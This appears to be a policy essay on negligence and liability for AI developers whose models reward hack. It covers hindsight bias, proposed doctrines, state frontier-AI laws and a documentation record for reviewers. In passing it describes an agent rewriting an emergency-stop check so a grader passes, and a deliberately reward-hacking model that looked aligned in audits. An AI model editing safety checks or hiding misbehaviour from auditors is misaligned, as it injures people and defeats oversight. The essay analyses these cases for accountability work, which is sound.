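A blind review would help an investigator judge whether the developer missed a usable warning. The investigator mixes transcripts from before the incident with transcripts from ordinary runs and gives them to engineers who don't know what happened. The engineers get as much time per transcript as the developer's staff would have had, and mark the ones they would report. If they mark 30% of the pre-incident transcripts and 25% of the ordinary ones, the transcripts contained little usable warning, even if reviewers who know the outcome find 80% of the pre-incident transcripts alarming.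 If the blind engineers mark 70% of the pre-incident transcripts and 5% of the ordinary ones, the developer missed something that ordinary attention would have caught.

Engineers who haven't heard of a famous incident may be hard to find, and a court can hardly hide from jurors that someone got hurt. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting a trial so that jurors judge the precautions before they learn the outcome, but acknowledge enormous practical difficulties. Regulators and auditors have more freedom to separate these steps.

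Using software to judge a developer's diligence doesn't automatically remove hindsight, because someone who writes a classifier after an incident builds their knowledge of the incident into it. It is fairer to rerun the monitor the developer had at the time, as Anthropic did after the Mythos 5 incident.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing what they find. A careful search can be evidence of reasonable care, but if it finds a risk, it also gives an injured person's lawyer evidence that the model could cause the harm and that the developer knew this. Proof that the developer knew can lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment.

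A developer's incentive to stay ignorant of a fault is strongest when the fault is expensive to repair. Suppose a training environment has a loophole with a 40% chance of causing a $100 million loss, and closing it would delay a product at a cost of $30 million. The expected loss is $40 million, so a reasonable developer would close it. But if the developer never looks for the loophole, the victims may have only a 50% chance of proving that it should have. The developer would then expect to pay $20 million in damages, which is $10 million less than the cost of closing the loophole. Looking becomes cheaper only if the victims' chance of winning is above 75%. If closing the loophole took a day's work, the developer would gain almost nothing by staying ignorant.

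Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive, but regulators often require them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because society depends on the companies to discover the risks. Many outside experts once worked for those companies, and may still own shares in them or need their permission to study the models. An injured person may therefore struggle to find anyone able and willing to explain what the developer should have done.

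### Two ways to shift the burden

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine to address the problem of proof. Normally, someone suing for negligence must produce evidence that the developer was careless before a jury can consider the claim. Under the doctrine, evidence that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough, and the jury could find for the victim without expert testimony about the training. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. The victim would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury.

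He defines a malfunction in two ways. The first definition covers seriously harmful behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, which would include the packing-machine agent's rewriting of the emergency-stop check. He justifies these definitions by arguing that such behaviour strongly suggests the developer either skipped a precaution that would have exposed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

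Inferring carelessness from the accident is reasonable when the harmful strategy was test editing, which is well known and easy to look for. The inference is weaker for a rare strategy that a competent search would miss. If jurors are prone to hindsight bias, allowing the inference also gives the bias more influence on their verdict, so a developer under this doctrine would need good records of its search.

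Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut this presumption for a particular system by publishing detailed studies of its behaviour, including how it fails. Independent testers would also have to test the system on a representative sample of real uses, with data and code that others could check. Each new use would require another review. Courts would also ask whether the developer had left unfavourable results out of its evidence.

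Rane's proposal rewards developers for investigating their systems and publishing what they find. But its presumption is too broad for reward hacking, since a developer can often predict the class of strategy from the environment. The proposed evidence also concerns the finished system, not the rewards that shaped it. Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic deliberately made to reward hack, looked aligned in ordinary audits, so a developer could satisfy most of Rane's conditions without examining the graders it used in training.

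To compare the rules, suppose two developers each train a packing-machine agent that later rewrites a safety check. The first developer used a strong model to search for ways to exploit its graders and fixed the ones it found, but missed one. The second did not test its graders for exploits.

| Rule | Searched and missed | Did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Should win if the search was reasonable, though its records may show that it suspected something | Should lose if a reasonable search would have found the route, but the victim has to prove that |
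| Malfunction doctrine | Faces a jury, with its records as a defence | Faces a jury, with little to offer in reply |
| Rane's presumption | Can rebut it, but only with published and independent tests | Can't rebut it |
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays |

Under ordinary negligence, the case against the second developer depends on what a search would have found. A reviewer can often test this by running the search now, using saved copies of the environment and a model that was available then. Without those copies, nobody can know what the search would have found, and a court could reasonably hold their absence against the developer. Ramakrishnan points to a precedent in cases about missing warnings, where judges have relaxed the burden of proving that the victim would have heeded a warning.

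Ramakrishnan argues that even when no search would have found the strategy, releasing a model with a large remaining risk can be careless, because a developer doesn't need to predict the exact form of a risk to know that it is large. He found no case in which an AI developer pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour had been impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all pleaded that they had taken reasonable precautions. His argument limits the protection that grade 5 gives, but it needs evidence that the remaining risk looked large at the time, such as a test programme too small to rule out a harmful failure rate. Otherwise developers would be at fault for every unknown strategy, the kind of result Lord Justice Diplock feared in *Doughty*.

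### Does strict liability avoid the problem?

Under strict liability, the worker with the crushed hand gets compensation without anyone having to decide what the developer could have foreseen. The rule would also remove the developer's incentive to stay ignorant in the loophole example, because it would expect to pay $40 million if it left the loophole open and $30 million if it closed it.

The victims would still have to prove causation, and punitive damages would depend on what the developer knew. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly. If it keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may prove that a criminal used the model. If it releases the weights, victims may never be able to show which model the criminal used, so harm from the riskier choice is harder to trace. A negligent release would at least count against the company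 under a negligence rule.

He also argues that strict liability works badly when losses exceed the company's assets. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in damage, and gives the cost and effect of three safety programmes. The last three columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost | Expected damage to everyone |
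|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, a developer that considers only its own costs would choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive programme instead, because a careful developer might escape liability. His figures only partly support this. Assuming the basic programme always led to liability, the advanced one would be cheaper only if it gave the developer a better than 60% chance of escaping liability. The comprehensive programme would cost at least $200 million even if it guaranteed escape, so the developer would never choose it, even though it would prevent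 $1.8 billion more in expected damage than the basic one.

The example therefore makes a stronger case for regulation in advance, which Ramakrishnan ultimately favors. He considers letting courts impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or hire independent auditors, and making directors personally liable after some catastrophes, but he doubts that these measures would be enough. He thinks the law should require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and independent parties should have the power to check their work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he wrote that such regulation might be premature, but he now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

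### Predictions, protection and outside investigators

Developers can reduce hindsight bias by writing down their predictions before training. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had assigned to events they believed had happened. Even an honest engineer's memory of what the team expected is therefore poor evidence for either side.

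A prediction needs to include a probability, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by listing every known hack as "possible". With probabilities, a regulator can also check a developer's record over many runs. Suppose a developer estimates a 1% chance that a hack will take over in each of 200 cases, and it happens in 8 of them. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, 8 or more would happen only about once in 1,000 times, so the regulator would have good reason to think the developer was underestimating its risks.

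Developers will write more candidly if the law protects good-faith searches. Rane would allow safe harbours (protection from liability under stated conditions) in low-risk or extraordinary cases. For reward hacking, a narrower rule seems better, under which a court would not treat a search as proof of guilty knowledge if the developer repaired what it found or recorded a reasonable judgement that a repair wasn't worth its cost. The protection would end if the developer found a serious fault and carried on without doing either. Without that limit, a company could learn from a search that its agent rewrites safety checks and still release the agent under legal protection.

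Outside investigators can establish facts missing from the developer's own record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that, after serious incidents, investigators run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Where possible, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Of these methods, retraining comes closest to showing whether a particular environment caused the harm, but repeating a frontier run would be very expensive and a smaller model might behave differently.

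METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, which removes one conflict of interest, but it could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. An investigator judging foreseeability needs a legal right to see the training record.

### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois now require large frontier developers to document some of their safety work. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists California's four main duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois phases in its law over two years. The New York entry below and California's deadline for reporting incidents come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

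| Law | In force | What large developers must publish or report | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework; a report with each new model; assessments of catastrophic risk, sent to the state; serious incidents, within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A safety framework; serious incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
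| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | A safety framework; a report with each new model; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents, within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

The main difference in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

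None of the three laws appears to regulate training objectives directly. The Illinois Act mentions reinforcement learning only in describing how to count the computing power that makes a model "frontier", and its listed duties don't mention rewards, graders or training environments. DLA Piper (2026) finds that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit requirement.

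A developer's own framework could still bring training under review. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act, including whether it followed its published framework. If the developer promised in the framework to check every training environment, the auditor can ask for evidence of those checks. The auditor has much less reason to look at the graders if the developer promised only to test the finished model, which unfortunately gives developers a reason to promise less.

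The laws also concern only very large harms. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. It doesn't define "foreseeable". One crushed hand falls below that threshold, as do the individual deaths in the chatbot lawsuits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only state attorneys general can enforce these laws, so an injured person can't sue under them. But that person's lawyer might use a broken promise in a developer's published framework as evidence of carelessness.

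*California SB 53* (2025) states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. That sentence is the closest the law comes to the negligence standard, but it expresses the legislature's intent and does not impose a duty on developers.

### A record for reviewers

The record below would fit on one page, with longer evidence attached. A reviewer could ask for it after any serious incident, though no current law requires it in this form.

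| Item | What the developer writes | Search or derivation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Date, people responsible, and where it keeps copies of the environment, grader and starting model | Saving the files, so that others can repeat the searches |
| 2. Routes to reward | Everything the model can change that affects the score, and which routes are unintended | Route tracing |
| 3. Known cases | Which published strategy classes apply, and the fact that rules out each of the others | Comparison with the catalogues |
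| 4. Forecast | The probability that each class takes over the run, and how the developer estimated it | Samples from the starting model; simulation where possible |
| 5. Solvable tasks | How many tasks it checked, how many were faulty, and what it did with them | Running known solutions; solving a sample from the instructions alone |
| 6. Attack on the grader | The attacking model, its budget, the confirmed exploits and the result after repair | Attempts to earn the reward without doing the task |
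| 7. Warnings in training | Rates of suspected hacking, gaps between visible and hidden scores, and reasons for every dismissed flag | Transcript review and a hidden grader |
| 8. Finished model | The number of independent tests, the failure rate they can't rule out, and the situations they omit | Behavioural audit |
| 9. Release | Remaining risks, precautions rejected on grounds of cost, and what would lead to withdrawal | Weighing the cost of each precaution against the loss it might prevent |

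The developer should complete items 1 to 6 before training starts and the rest before release. It should add corrections as new, dated entries instead of editing old ones. It could also give a sealed copy to an outside body at each stage so that others can verify the dates. A small firm that adapts someone else's model could fill in most items in a sentence or two, and write "not done" where it skipped a search. That admission may count against it in court, but a reviewer can then judge whether skipping the search was reasonable for, say, a tool that sorts invoices.
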